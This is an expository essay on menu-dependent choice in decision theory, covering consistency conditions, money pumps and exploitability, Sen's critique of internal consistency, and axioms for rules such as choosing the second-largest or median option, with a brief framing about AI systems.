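# Norm-following, menu-dependent choice and exploitability in AI systems

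## Choice functions, consistency conditions and money pumps

Choice is menu-dependent when the ranking of two options changes with what else is on offer. Such choice has interested economists and philosophers since at least the 1950s because it fails the tests that rational choice theory uses to distinguish consistent agents from inconsistent ones. According to the theory, someone who knows an inconsistent agent's preferences can offer it a series of trades, each of which it willingly accepts, that leave it with what it had at the start and less money. It is disputed whether agents whose choices merely depend on the menu can be exploited in this way. The question matters in practice for AI systems, whose choices can change depending on the available options, with or without good reason.

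In the usual example, a host cuts a cake into small (s), medium (m) and large (l) slices. A guest takes s from a plate of s and m, but takes m from a plate of s, m and l. The guest would rather have more cake, but follows a rule of manners that Xu (2007), in *Norm-Constrained Choices*, quotes from the economist Amartya Sen: "never pick the largest slice of cake". Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, studied the general rule of taking the second largest option if one option is uniquely the largest, and otherwise taking one of the largest. Anyone who knows this rule can predict all of the guest's choices, including s from a plate of s and l, and m from a plate of m and l.

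### The guest and the standard tests

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. A choice function is a rule C that gives, for every menu S, the option or options C(S) that the agent chooses from S. C(S) is never empty, and if it has several members the agent would take any of them. The guest's choice function looks like this:

| Menu | The guest takes |
|---|---|
| {s, m} | s |
| {s, l} | s |
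| {m, l} | m |
| {s, m, l} | m |

The chooser need not be a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences counts machines, plants and institutions as agents without preferences in the sense of states of mind. Their behaviour may still fit a choice function, and one can then speak of preferences reconstructed from their choices without making any claim about a mental life.

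Contraction consistency, or condition alpha, requires an agent that chooses an option from a menu to also choose it from any smaller menu drawn from it that still contains that option. The guest takes m from {s, m, l} but takes s when l is removed, even though m is still available. These two observed choices are enough to show that the guest violates alpha.

Expansion consistency, or condition gamma, requires an agent that chooses an option from each of several menus to also choose it from their union. The guest takes s from both {s, m} and {s, l}, so gamma requires taking s from {s, m, l}, but the guest takes m. Xu explains this violation by arguing that only the smaller slice is a modest choice when there are two, while a guest offered three can leave the smallest and still behave modestly.

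The weak axiom of revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, requires that if an agent chooses x from a menu that contains y, it never chooses y and not x from another menu that contains both. The guest also violates this axiom, choosing s over m from one menu and m over s from another. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss the same pattern in another of Sen's cases, a diner who leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two, and agree with Sen that it violates most of the standard consistency conditions.

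### Why the conditions matter

One fixed ranking can explain an agent's behaviour exactly when its choices satisfy both alpha and gamma. More precisely, suppose that C is defined on every non-empty menu drawn from a finite set of options. Then C satisfies alpha and gamma exactly when there is a relation R, read "at least as good as" and the same for all menus, such that the agent always chooses the options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu.

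Suppose an agent chooses by such a relation. An option that is at least as good as everything on a large menu is at least as good as everything on any part of it, which gives alpha. An option that is at least as good as everything on each of several menus is at least as good as everything on their union, which gives gamma. Conversely, suppose a choice function satisfies both conditions, and define x R y to hold exactly when x is in C({x, y}). If x is in C(S), then by alpha x is in C({x, y}) for every y in S, so x is at least as good as everything in S. If x is at least as good as everything in S, then x is in C({x, y}) for every y in S, so by gamma x is in C(S).

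So if an agent satisfies both conditions, its choices from pairs determine its choices from every larger menu. This isn't true of the guest. Someone who had only seen the guest choose from pairs would infer that the guest prefers smaller slices, and would wrongly predict the choice of s from the full plate.

The weak axiom is a little stronger than alpha and gamma together, because it also makes the ranking transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Suppose an eater without manners wants the heaviest slice but cannot see a difference of 4 grams. This eater will take either slice when offered 100 and 104 grams, or 104 and 108, but picks 108 over 100. When all three are offered, 104 and 108 are acceptable and 100 is not. These choices all follow from a single relation, so alpha and gamma hold. The weak axiom fails because 100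 and 104 are both acceptable when offered as a pair, but adding 108 makes 100 unacceptable while 104 remains acceptable.

Schenone (2023) observes that the weak axiom ensures both that the preference revealed by the choices is complete and transitive and that this preference explains the choices. When the axiom fails, one of these two properties fails, but an observer cannot tell which from the axiom's failure alone. In the guest's case, it is the second. An option x is revealed to be at least as good as y if the guest takes x from some menu that contains y. The guest has taken s when m was available and m when s was available, so the two rank level, and both rank above l. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it does not explain the choices, because someone who ranked s and m level would take either of them from {s, m}, and the guest only ever takes s.

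### The money pump

A formal test does not by itself give anyone a reason to care about passing it. The best-known attempt to supply one is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept or had for free. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book in a Cambridge series on decision theory, opens with a version set in a university in 1955. A new professor can have one of three contracts:

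- A, a full professorship at $5,000
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500
- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000

The professor prefers A to B because A has the higher rank and pays only slightly less, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But C pays enough more than A to outweigh the difference in rank, so the professor prefers C to A. Each preference in this cycle is easy to sympathise with on its own, which is how such cycles can arise in people who are not obviously confused.

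The professor starts with contract A. The dean, who is corrupt, lets the professor know that a better contract is available for $20.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Fee | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $20 | $60 |

After three trades, each of which the professor considers an improvement, the professor holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. The dean can then point to contract C again.

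The size of the fee does not matter, and charging for the last trade alone would be enough. The argument does require that an agent who strictly prefers one thing to another will give up something, perhaps very little, to get it. Otherwise the professor could avoid exploitation by never paying for anything. The professor also judges each offer as if it were the last. An agent who foresaw all three would stop after the first trade, though *Money-Pump Arguments* constructs other sequences that are meant to exploit agents with foresight too.

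### What it takes to be exploitable

An agent is exploitable if someone who knows no more than it does can cause it a sure loss by its own standards. This definition is fairly strict because an agent can lose money in a trade even when nothing is wrong with its preferences.

The loss must be a loss by the agent's own preferences. A collector who swaps a gold coin for a rare stamp loses nothing if the collector prefers the stamp, though a goldsmith might think the trade foolish. The professor does lose, because the professor cares about money and ends with the same contract and less money. A loss of anything else the agent cares about would also count. The loss is measured against refusing every offer, which would have let the professor keep A without paying.

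The agent must also know the whole series of offers in advance. People who buy an umbrella an hour before a friend gives them one have wasted their money, but only because they did not know about the gift. As told, the story of the dean does not meet this condition, since nothing suggests that the professor expected the second and third offers.

The opponent in a money pump also must not hold private information. A bookmaker who already knows the result of a race can take money from bettors even if their preferences and beliefs are entirely consistent. The same restriction applies to Dutch books, which are sets of bets at the agent's own odds that lose the agent money whatever happens.

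The easiest part of the definition to overlook is that the loss must be sure. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes forcing pumps, in which the agent's preferences require it to go along at every step, from non-forcing ones, in which it may go along but could just as well refuse at some step. For example, someone may be unable to rank an apple against an orange, even if a cent is added to or taken from either one. This person might swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for the apple minus a cent. But they might equally well stop at the orange, in which case the trader has only exchanged one fruit for another, so the loss is not sure.

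The argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* is about whether preferences are rational, so a possible pump counts against them as much as an actual one, however unlikely the offers are. But for someone deciding whether to let a machine trade on their behalf, it matters how likely those offers are and how much accepting them would cost.

### Cycles, menus and noise

People call an agent "inconsistent" for at least three reasons, which are easy to confuse because a short record of choices can look the same under all of them.

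One is cyclic preference, as with the professor. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then for every option on the menu {A, B, C} there is another it prefers. Whichever option it chooses, it would reject that option if offered only those two. A cycle therefore always violates alpha once all three options appear together.

The reverse does not hold, since menu-dependent choice need not involve a cycle. The guest violates alpha, but in pairs takes s over m, m over l and s over l, which is a consistent ranking from small to large. The dean's method therefore cannot exploit the guest as long as each offer is a swap between two slices and the guest treats it as a menu of two.

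An agent's choices may also vary at random, so that it takes s from {s, m} today and m from the same menu tomorrow. An agent that ignores l and always tosses a fair coin between s and m has a one-in-four chance, on a single trial of each menu, of taking s from {s, m} and m from {s, m, l}, just as the well-mannered guest would. Over ten trials of each menu, its chance of matching the guest every time is below one in a million, so repeated trials can distinguish the two. Random variation can also cost an agent money. If this agent is offered swaps between s and m at a cent each, and accepts whenever the coin lands heads, it may trade one item for the other and back again, losing two cents. But the chance that it accepts both swaps is only one in four, so a trader cannot rely on it to do so.

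Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. For agents like the guest, it is less clear what counts as a loss, so a money pump does not avoid this problem as easily as it seems to. The essay *Rational choice* proposes that an agent goes wrong by its own lights if a sequence of choices can lead it to an outcome it would not have picked from everything available at the start. Under this test, violating alpha is not always a fault, and even some agents with cyclic preferences pass if they would be content with several of the available outcomes and avoid the one that is pure loss. Violating gamma is always a fault, so the guest, who violates gamma, fails the test. However, *Money-Pump Arguments* counts an agent as exploited only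 if it pays for what it could have kept for free, which is different from ending up with an outcome it would not have picked from the full menu.

The two standards would rarely differ for an agent with one fixed ranking. They can differ for the guest, who chooses s over m from a pair but m over s from the full plate. Before counting any loss, we have to decide which of these choices reflects "the agent's own standards". Which of cyclic preference, menu dependence and random variation exposes an agent to a sure loss?

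## Why a menu can change what it is reasonable to choose

A table of what the guest took from each plate does not include the guest's reason for taking the smaller of two slices, so we cannot tell from it what the guest's own standards are. Sen turned this into a general claim in 1993, calling the idea of internal consistency of choice "essentially confused". The statements "the medium slice is better than the small one" and "the small slice is better than the medium one" contradict each other, but taking the medium slice from one plate and the small slice from another involves no contradiction, because taking a slice asserts nothing. To find a contradiction, an observer has to assume something about what the guest wants that the choices themselves do not show, such as that the guest always takes the best slice and that only size makes a slice better.

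Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, accepts that economists still have pragmatic reasons to use the consistency conditions, but argues that nobody can defend them without an external reference. For example, it may be sensible to assume the weak axiom when predicting what shoppers will buy, if there is reason to think they care only about what they take home.

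Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, separates a negative claim from a positive one in Sen's argument. The negative claim is that no formal condition, not even alpha, holds for all rational choices. The positive claim is that such a condition has force only given some assumption about what the agent prefers. The positive claim could be true and the negative one false if there were a condition that every rational agent satisfied once the observer described the options as the agent sees them. Sen supports both claims with examples of people who violate alpha for what look like good reasons, of quite different kinds.

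### Criteria that refer to the menu

The diner who leaves the last apple, but takes one when there are two, violates both alpha and gamma. Let x be taking nothing, and let y and z be taking one apple or the other. The diner chooses y from {x, y, z} but not from {x, y}, which violates alpha. The diner also chooses x from both {x, y} and {x, z}, so gamma requires choosing x from {x, y, z}, but the diner chooses y. The diner is following a rule against taking the last piece of fruit, and whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket.

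Sen's 1997 article *Maximization and the Act of Choice* gives several reasons for this sort of restraint. People may want a reputation for being considerate, think it wrong to deprive others, dislike the looks they get when they grab things, or follow the convention without thinking about it. A record of dinner parties would not show which reason a diner had, but one who cared only about reputation would presumably take the last apple when alone.

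A strong desire can also outweigh manners. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, imagine someone who is extraordinarily fond of mangoes and has not eaten one for five years. This person may take the last mango from the tray at a party but would still leave the last pear. So a norm may be one of several things a person weighs rather than a prohibition.

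A moderate voter who always wants the middle candidate violates the same conditions for reasons unrelated to manners. Suppose five candidates are numbered from 1 on the left to 5 on the right. The voter picks 3 when all five stand, but picks 2 when only 1, 2 and 3 stand. This violates alpha because 3 is still available. The voter also violates gamma, which requires picking 2 from all five because the voter picks 2 from {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}. Such a voter might regard the middle of the available range as the safest compromise. A voter whose views were closest to candidate 3's would vote for 3 whenever 3 stood, and would satisfy both conditions.

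Bhattacharyya and colleagues also discuss an arbitrator from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, who considers how far each of two parties falls short of the most it could have had. Suppose the arbitrator wants to make the larger shortfall as small as possible. In the table, (7, 3) means the first party gets 7 and the second gets 3.

| Settlement | Shortfalls with all four available | Shortfalls without (0, 10) |
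|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 and 5 | 5 and 0 |
| (7, 3) | 3 and 7 | 3 and 2 |
| (10, 0) | 0 and 10 | 0 and 5 |
| (0, 10) | 10 and 0 | not available |

With all four settlements available, the arbitrator picks (5, 5). Without (0, 10), the most the second party can get is 5, so it would give up nothing by accepting (5, 5), while the first party would still get 5 less than its maximum. The arbitrator therefore switches to (7, 3), which violates alpha. It switches because it is trying to treat the two parties fairly, and no rule forbids any of the settlements.

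### Menus that carry information

In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. This violates alpha, since the person chooses to stay at home from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. Sen attributes the change to the "epistemic value" of the menu, meaning that the person learns something about the acquaintance from it.

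Bossert and Suzumura explain the choices by distinguishing the options on the menu from the outcomes that the person cares about. The person ranks tea in a house without cocaine first, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people use cocaine, and taking cocaine last. This ranking never changes. When the acquaintance offers only tea, the house may or may not be one where people use cocaine. The offer of cocaine rules out tea in a house without it, so staying at home becomes the best outcome available.

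Suppose that tea in a house without cocaine is worth 1 to the person, staying at home is worth 0, and tea in a house with cocaine is worth −4. If the person thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the house has cocaine, going to tea is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so they accept. They would accept at any chance below one in five. If the host also offers cocaine, the person learns that the house has it, so tea is now worth −4 and they stay at home. So even someone who maximises expected value, as standard decision theory recommends, can violate alpha if an observer describes the options only as "tea", "cocaine" and "home".

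Luce and Raiffa gave an earlier example. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish when the menu lists only steak and fish. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer changes the order to steak. In the customer's experience, only good restaurants serve those dishes, so the customer now trusts this one to cook a steak well.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the customer from the diner. The customer's criterion, the quality of the steak, does not refer to the menu, which only provides evidence of that quality. A customer who already knew that the kitchen was good would order steak whether or not the menu included frog's legs. But nobody can state the diner's rule about the last apple without referring to what else is in the basket, and learning more about the apple would not make it polite to take.

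Baccelli objects that the tea example depends on the order of the offers. If the acquaintance first offers tea or cocaine and later offers only tea, the person will stay at home both times, because they already know that the acquaintance uses cocaine. Baccelli thinks a choice function should describe what the agent would choose after learning everything that the menus reveal, and on that reading the person does not violate alpha. As Baccelli acknowledges, this assumes that all the menus belong to a single real situation. If each menu is instead a separate hypothetical invitation, the person still violates alpha.

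Baccelli's point about order matters for exploitability whichever reading is right. Repeatedly adding cocaine to the offer and removing it would change this person's mind only once, whereas repeatedly adding and removing a second apple would change the diner's choice every time.

### Reactions to a curtailed menu

People may also object to the removal of an option. Baccelli describes a case from Sen's 1997 article in which a liberal reader lives under an authoritarian government. Offered the official newspaper, a dissident newspaper or no newspaper, the reader chooses the official one. If the dissident paper is removed, the reader chooses no newspaper, to avoid letting the government make the choice. This violates alpha, because the official paper is still available but the reader no longer chooses it.

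In a similar example from Sen's 1993 article, someone chooses to fast when they could eat well, but eats what little they have when there isn't enough food for a proper meal. Going without food is only a fast if one could have eaten, and a person without enough food has lost what Sen calls the "freedom to reject".

Some protesters refuse everything on the menu. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, the economists Gaertner and Xu developed a theory in 2004 in which an agent may reject every option because of how the menu came about. The set of chosen options, C(S), is then empty, which the usual definition of a choice function does not allow. An observer can avoid this by listing refusal as an option, such as "no newspaper" in Sen's example, but only if the observer realises that refusal is possible.

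People can react to a restriction without making a principled protest. *Grabbing The Forbidden Fruit* (2025) proposes a model of the "forbidden fruit effect", in which restrictions make people want things more, and cites earlier research on alcohol, eating and media choice. Suppose someone picks juice when the host offers wine, beer and juice, but picks beer after the host takes the wine away. These choices violate alpha in the same way as the newspaper reader's. The reader could defend both choices, but the drinker might be annoyed if someone pointed out theirs. An observer could not detect this difference from the choices alone, which gives some support to Sen's positive claim.

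### Who chooses, and for whom

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* gives the example of a guest at a garden party who notices the most comfortable chair and would be delighted if the host assigned it to them, but will not rush to take it. The chairs are the same in both cases, and only who chooses differs. Sen calls this chooser dependence. It does not violate alpha or gamma, which compare choices from different menus, but it undermines the inference that someone who leaves a chair for others would rather not sit in it.

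The same article discusses a story by the economist Ragnar Frisch about choosing with someone else in mind. Frisch's wife offers him two fine cakes. He would like one of them more, but thinks only her preference matters, because he wants to leave her the cake she prefers. With three cakes, choosing this way can lead him to violate alpha. Suppose that both of them like lemon cake best, then chocolate, then almond. If Frisch leaves his wife her favourite and chooses the one he likes best from the rest, he takes chocolate when all three are available, but almond when only chocolate and almond are.

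Some people will take an opportunity only if others have it too. An employee might decline an afternoon off that the manager offers to nobody else, but accept it if the whole office can go. The employee can leave or stay in both cases, so the menu is the same. A choice function gives one answer for each menu, so the employee does not even have a choice function over these menus. Baccelli gives a similar example of a polite diner who can take the last apple only if the host has already had some fruit. Baccelli thinks Sen could have used such cases to press the objection further, because they look perfectly coherent even though the agent has no choice function over the options as described.

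### Culmination and comprehensive outcomes

Sen's remedy is to describe outcomes more fully. A culmination outcome is the end result alone, such as which chair one sits in. A comprehensive outcome also includes how the result was chosen, by whom and from what menu. The guest at the garden party prefers the best chair when comparing culmination outcomes, but prefers taking another chair to grabbing the best one when comparing comprehensive outcomes. The guest's behaviour therefore doesn't conflict with their preferences.

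*Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) illustrates the difference with Mike, a guest who wants an apple and faces four situations at two dinner parties.

| Situation | Menu of culmination outcomes | Mike's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two apples are left on the plate | apple, apple, nothing | an apple |
| The host hands Mike the last apple | apple, nothing | an apple |
| The last apple is on the plate | apple, nothing | nothing |
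| A drunk guest hands Mike the last apple, loudly joking about manners | apple, nothing | nothing |

The last three situations have the same culmination outcomes, but Mike does not make the same choice in all of them. Their comprehensive outcomes differ, and most people would understand each of his choices. Mike can accept the apple from the host because the host has made the decision, but accepting it from the drunk guest would mean publicly admitting that he had wanted it. People disagree about how much detail of this kind an observer may include, since any choices can be made to look consistent with enough detail.

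### Framing and real changes of menu

Sen distinguishes all of these cases from framing, in which people respond differently to the same decision because someone has worded it differently. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation when told that nine in ten patients survive, but refuses it when told that one in ten dies. The operation and the alternatives are the same. When the menu changes, by contrast, the person faces a different decision. If shown both versions together, the patient would have to admit that the two descriptions are equivalent, whereas the diner could point out that one basket has a second apple.

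The distinction is less sharp in practice. A surgeon who chooses to mention deaths may be hinting at something, in which case the wording carries information, as the offer of cocaine does. A real change of menu also does not guarantee a good reason to choose differently. A shopper might switch to a more expensive subscription only because the seller has added a third, clearly worse one. Unless the third subscription reveals something about the others, the shopper may be no more able to justify switching than the patient is.

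### How much of Sen's claim survives

After discussing the examples of fasting, tea and apples, Baccelli accepts the positive claim but has doubts about the negative one. The person who fasts cares about having a real choice, so is best understood as choosing between menus and preferring the one with plenty of food to the one with little. These choices satisfy alpha. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake violates alpha when the options are particular slices, but satisfies it when the options are "the largest", "the second largest" and so on. Baccelli admits that such redescriptions do not remove the original violations, but in each case alpha holds under some description close to how the agent thinks about the choice.

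But the observer has to know what the agent cares about to find that description. Baccelli imagines that each agent has a twin who makes the same choices and starts with the same beliefs, but lacks the relevant concern. The polite diner's twin cares nothing for manners, yet leaves an apple when it is the only one and takes one when there are two. Only the diner's choices make sense, though the twin's choice function is identical. This is a strong argument for the positive claim because the two differ only in their preferences.

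Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a general method for redescribing options. For each option, the observer groups together the menus in which choosing it amounts to the same thing, given the agent's concerns. The observer then replaces the option with new ones, one for each group. Two choices count as different if they differ in relevant features, even if they are equally bad. For example, taking the only pear on a tray may be just as rude as taking one of many pears after the hostess has said that the apples come from her own trees, but the two are still different acts.

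For the diner, the method splits "apple y" into "y, when it is the last apple" and "y, when there are others", but treats taking nothing as the same option in every basket. The one-apple menu then contains "nothing" and "y, when it is the last apple", while the two-apple menu contains "nothing" and each apple "when there are others". The first menu is no longer part of the second, so under alpha the diner's choice from one no longer restricts the choice from the other. But the two-apple menu is still part of the three-apple menu. A diner who took y from three apples, but took nothing when only y and z were left, would still violate alpha, and the rule about last apples would not explain the violation.

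Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that if the original choices satisfy alpha, the weak axiom, or the requirement that a single complete and transitive ranking explains them, the redescribed choices satisfy the same condition. But the redescribed choices can satisfy all three conditions even if the original ones violate alpha. How much the conditions rule out depends on which distinctions the observer makes. If the observer makes none, the standard theory applies unchanged, but if the observer treats every option as different whenever the menu changes, no choice function can violate any of the conditions.

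Bossert and Suzumura, who build norms into the theory in their own way, say the result lets the theory coexist peacefully with Sen's criticism. Bhattacharyya and colleagues disagree, and they don't think their own method achieves this either, because an observer can use it only after finding out which norms the agent cares about. This is the external information that Sen said was necessary. They seem to be right, since the formal work shows how to use a norm once an observer has identified it, but not how to identify it from the choices.

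A violation of alpha therefore shows that the observer has not described the options as the agent sees them, that the agent does not choose consistently among them, or both. It does not show which. Because the observer may have missed some of the agent's concerns, Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that an observer can call the agent incoherent only on the condition that the description is complete. They also reject the assumption that every apparent inconsistency must have a hidden concern behind it. Someone who excuses a violation by appealing to a norm has to say what the norm is, and can be wrong about it, as the example of the diner who takes nothing from two apples shows.

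## Positional norms as choice rules

A rule against taking the largest slice leaves open what a guest should do when two slices are equally large, or when there is only one. Baigent and Gaertner settled such cases with an exact formula. Suppose R ranks the slices by size. Let G(S, R) be the set of largest slices on menu S, which has several members if there is a tie. Let G*(S, R) be the same set if it has exactly one member, and empty otherwise. In the notation of Bossert and Suzumura, the guest chooses

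C(S) = G(S \ G*(S, R), R)

where the backslash means "without". In words, the guest sets aside any uniquely largest slice and then takes the largest of the rest. This is a positional norm, meaning a rule that permits or forbids an option because of its rank on the menu. In the table, l′ is a second slice of the same size as l.

| Menu | The guest sets aside | The guest takes |
|---|---|---|
| {s, m} | m | s |
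| {s, l} | l | s |
| {m, l} | l | m |
| {s, m, l} | l | m |
| {s, l, l′} | nothing | l or l′ |
| {s}, {m} or {l} | the only slice | nothing |

It is unclear whether the last row belongs in the table. Baigent and Gaertner require C(S) to have at least one member, so Bossert and Suzumura infer that the rule does not cover plates with one slice. Xu instead reads Baigent and Gaertner as allowing the guest to take the only slice.

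Bossert and Suzumura also object to the treatment of ties. Baigent and Gaertner's informal statement allows the guest to take either of two equally large slices, but their formula puts both in C(S). The two versions agree if C(S) contains every slice the guest would be willing to take, rather than what the guest ends up with.

The formula also covers the diner who leaves the last apple, if taking nothing counts as an option of size zero. The diner then leaves a single apple because it is the uniquely largest option, but can take one of two equal apples because neither is uniquely largest.

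### Conditions that single out the rule

Baigent and Gaertner proved that choices follow their rule exactly when they meet a set of conditions stated without reference to manners or size. Xu found five such conditions for a simpler version without ties, in which the guest takes at most one slice and leaves a lone slice on the plate. An agent's choices meet all five exactly when the agent follows this version for some ranking of the options.

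| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Emptiness for single options | The guest leaves a lone slice. | C({x}) = ∅ |
| Non-emptiness for other menus | The guest takes something from every larger menu. | C(S) ≠ ∅ if S has at least two members |
| Constrained contraction consistency | Every menu of three or more contains a reference option, which the guest does not take, such that alpha holds as long as this option stays on the menu. | For some a* in S with C(S) ≠ {a*}: if a* ∈ T ⊆ U ⊆ S and C(U) ⊆ T, then C(T) = C(U) |
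| Anti-unanimity | If the guest takes x over y and x over z, the guest does not take x when all three are available. | If C({x, y}) = C({x, z}) = {x}, then C({x, y, z}) ≠ {x} |
| Consistency of a revealed norm | If the guest passes over x on the full menu, and again when x is paired with what the guest took there, the guest passes over x in every pair from that menu. | If x ∈ S, C(S) ≠ {x} and C({x} ∪ C(S)) ≠ {x}, then C({x, y}) ≠ {x} for every other y in S |

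To see why these conditions leave only one rule, call y "larger" than x if the guest takes x from {x, y}. The last condition rules out cycles, such as taking s over m, m over l and l over s, so the guest's choices from pairs determine a single order of all the options.

From a menu of three slices, the guest must take the middle one. Anti-unanimity rules out the smallest, because the guest chooses it over each of the other two when offered only a pair. Constrained contraction consistency rules out the largest, because if the guest took it from the three, they would also have to take it when it was paired with the reference option, and the guest never takes the larger of two slices.

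The guest cannot take the largest slice on a longer menu either, for the same reason. Suppose the guest takes a slice when at least two larger ones are available. If the reference option is smaller than the slice taken, the guest would again have to take the larger of two slices, which is impossible. If the reference option is larger, the observer can remove everything except the slice taken, the reference option and one other larger slice. The guest would then have to take the smallest of three, which is also impossible. So the guest always takes the second largest.

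Anti-unanimity contradicts gamma, which requires the guest to take x from all three options in exactly the cases where anti-unanimity forbids it. But the guest's choices still satisfy alpha in many cases. If five slices are numbered from smallest to largest, the guest takes slice 4. The guest still takes it if slice 1, 2 or 3 is removed, and gives it up only if slice 5 is removed. Someone who gave up slice 4 because slice 2 was gone would not be following this rule.

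### Choosing the middle

Gaertner and Xu (1999), in *On rationalizability of choice functions*, characterized the rule of choosing the median option. A moderate voter who always wants the middle candidate follows this rule. They observed that the rule violates most of the standard conditions on contracting and expanding menus. When a menu has an even number of options, Gaertner and Xu include both middle options in C(S), while Xu (2007) has the agent choose the lower one.

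| Menu | Second largest | Lower median |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 3 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 4 | 3 |

The two rules lead to different choices only when there are four or more slices, so an observer who has seen someone choose from at most three cannot tell which rule that person follows.

Xu's conditions for the lower median again include anti-unanimity and the requirement to take something from every menu with at least two options. The agent must now take a lone option as well. The other two conditions are:

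- **Minimal consistency of rejection:** if the agent does not take x from {x, y, z} or from {x, y}, it does not take x from {x, z} either.
- **Independence of rejected alternatives:** every menu S of three or more contains two options x and y, neither of them chosen, whose joint removal changes nothing. In symbols, C(T) = C(T \ {x, y}) for any menu T within S that contains x, y and at least one other option.

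Xu's formula for the second condition applies to every subset of S, which is too strong because removing x and y from {x, y} leaves nothing to choose. The proof needs only the weaker version given here.

The first condition again rules out cycles, and together with anti-unanimity it ensures that the agent takes the middle option of any three. The second condition requires the agent to take a from {x, y, a} for every other option a on the menu. So every other option lies between x and y, which are therefore the ends of the menu. Removing the ends repeatedly leaves two or three options, and the agent's choice from those is already known.

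The median chooser satisfies alpha in fewer cases than the modest guest does. Given options 1 to 5, the median chooser picks 3, and it still picks 3 if 1 and 5 are both removed. But it switches to 2 if only 5 is removed, and to 4 if 1 and 2 are removed.

In a companion paper, *On the structure of choice under different external references*, Gaertner and Xu (1999) gave a common axiomatic structure to the rules of choosing the largest, the second largest and the median option. This makes it easier to see where ordinary maximization agrees with the other two rules and where it differs.

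In Xu's still wider framework, a norm removes some options from each menu, and the agent takes the best of the rest according to a fixed ranking. Xu calls this norm-constrained rationalizability. The norm need not refer to rank. Under what Xu calls a weak protest norm, an agent refuses a whole menu if it would refuse each option on it when offered alone, and otherwise takes the best option. This fits Sen's newspaper reader, who refuses the official paper when it is the only one but may buy it when there are others. Whenever this reader takes anything from a reduced menu, the choice satisfies alpha, so the reader departs from the standard theory much less than a positional chooser does.

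### What the rules predict

An observer who knows the rule and the scale can predict the agent's choice from a menu it has never faced, and one contrary choice refutes the prediction. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to choose one slice from each menu of two or more slices drawn from s, m and l, and the rule allows only one of them. An agent that picked uniformly at random would follow the rule on all four menus one time in 24. With four slices there are 20,736 ways, and the rule still allows only one.

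If the observer does not know the scale, the rule is less restrictive, because it allows a different set of choices for each of the 24 orderings of four options. In *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements*, Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022) counted the patterns of choice that remain when differences in labelling are ignored, and found 864. Taking the second largest, taking the lower median and always taking the best option in a fixed ranking each count as one pattern, so by this count the modest guest is exactly as predictable as one who always takes the largest slice.

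Some theories of imperfect rationality rule out much less. Giarlotta and colleagues found that 324 of the 864 patterns, including the guest's, fit a model of limited attention, in which the agent takes the best of the options it notices. Someone who preferred smaller slices but noticed only the two largest on any plate would make the same choices as the guest without trying to be polite.

The observer also doesn't need to see many choices. Ten slices of different sizes give 1,013 menus with at least two slices. The guest's choices from the 45 pairs reveal the order of all ten, which determines the other 968 choices. Kalai (2003) proved a related result in *Learnability and rationality of choice* for agents with one fixed ranking. The number of examples needed to learn such an agent's choices grows only in proportion to the number of options, although each new option doubles the number of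 possible menus.

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) measures order differently, by the minimum number of rankings needed for at least one of them to explain the choice from each menu. An ordinary maximizer needs one. The guest with three slices needs two: a ranking that favors smaller slices explains the choices from pairs, and any ranking with m at the top explains the choice from the full plate.

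For N options, choosing the second largest requires log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is 10 for 1,000 options. Choosing the median requires more than N − 6√N, or over 800 for 1,000 options. No choice function needs more than N − 1, and as N grows, almost all need that many. On this measure, choosing the median therefore looks nearly as disorderly as choosing at random, even though the rule can be stated in one short sentence. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude and suggest that a median chooser may be balancing two opposed rankings on every menu. The measure seems better at showing how far a rule is from maximization than how hard it is to predict.

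### Pairs, ties and copies

When there are only two slices, the second largest is also the smallest. If a plate holds slices of 20 and 200 grams, a guest following the norm has to take the 20-gram slice, whatever they prefer.

The median is not well defined for a pair, and Kalai and colleagues leave it undefined for all menus with an even number of options. Under Gaertner and Xu's convention, the agent will take either option from any pair, so its choices from pairs give no information about the scale. Its choices from three options show which one lies between the others, but no set of choices shows which end of the scale is which, because a voter who always chose the middle would behave identically if left and right were swapped.

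Ties cause trouble when versions of a rule treat them differently. Lahiri (2000), in *Axiomatic Analysis of Choosing The Second Best*, avoided the problem by considering only menus without ties. Banerjee (2022), in *Characterization of a second-best rationalizable choice function with full domain*, studied an agent that takes a second-best option if there is one and a best option otherwise. Suppose a plate holds slices of 50, 200 and 200 grams. Under Baigent and Gaertner's rule, the guest takes one of the 200-gram slices. But if "second best" means the next size down, the guest must take the 50-gram slice. If one of the large slices weighed 201 grams instead, the guest would take the 200-gram slice under either rule.

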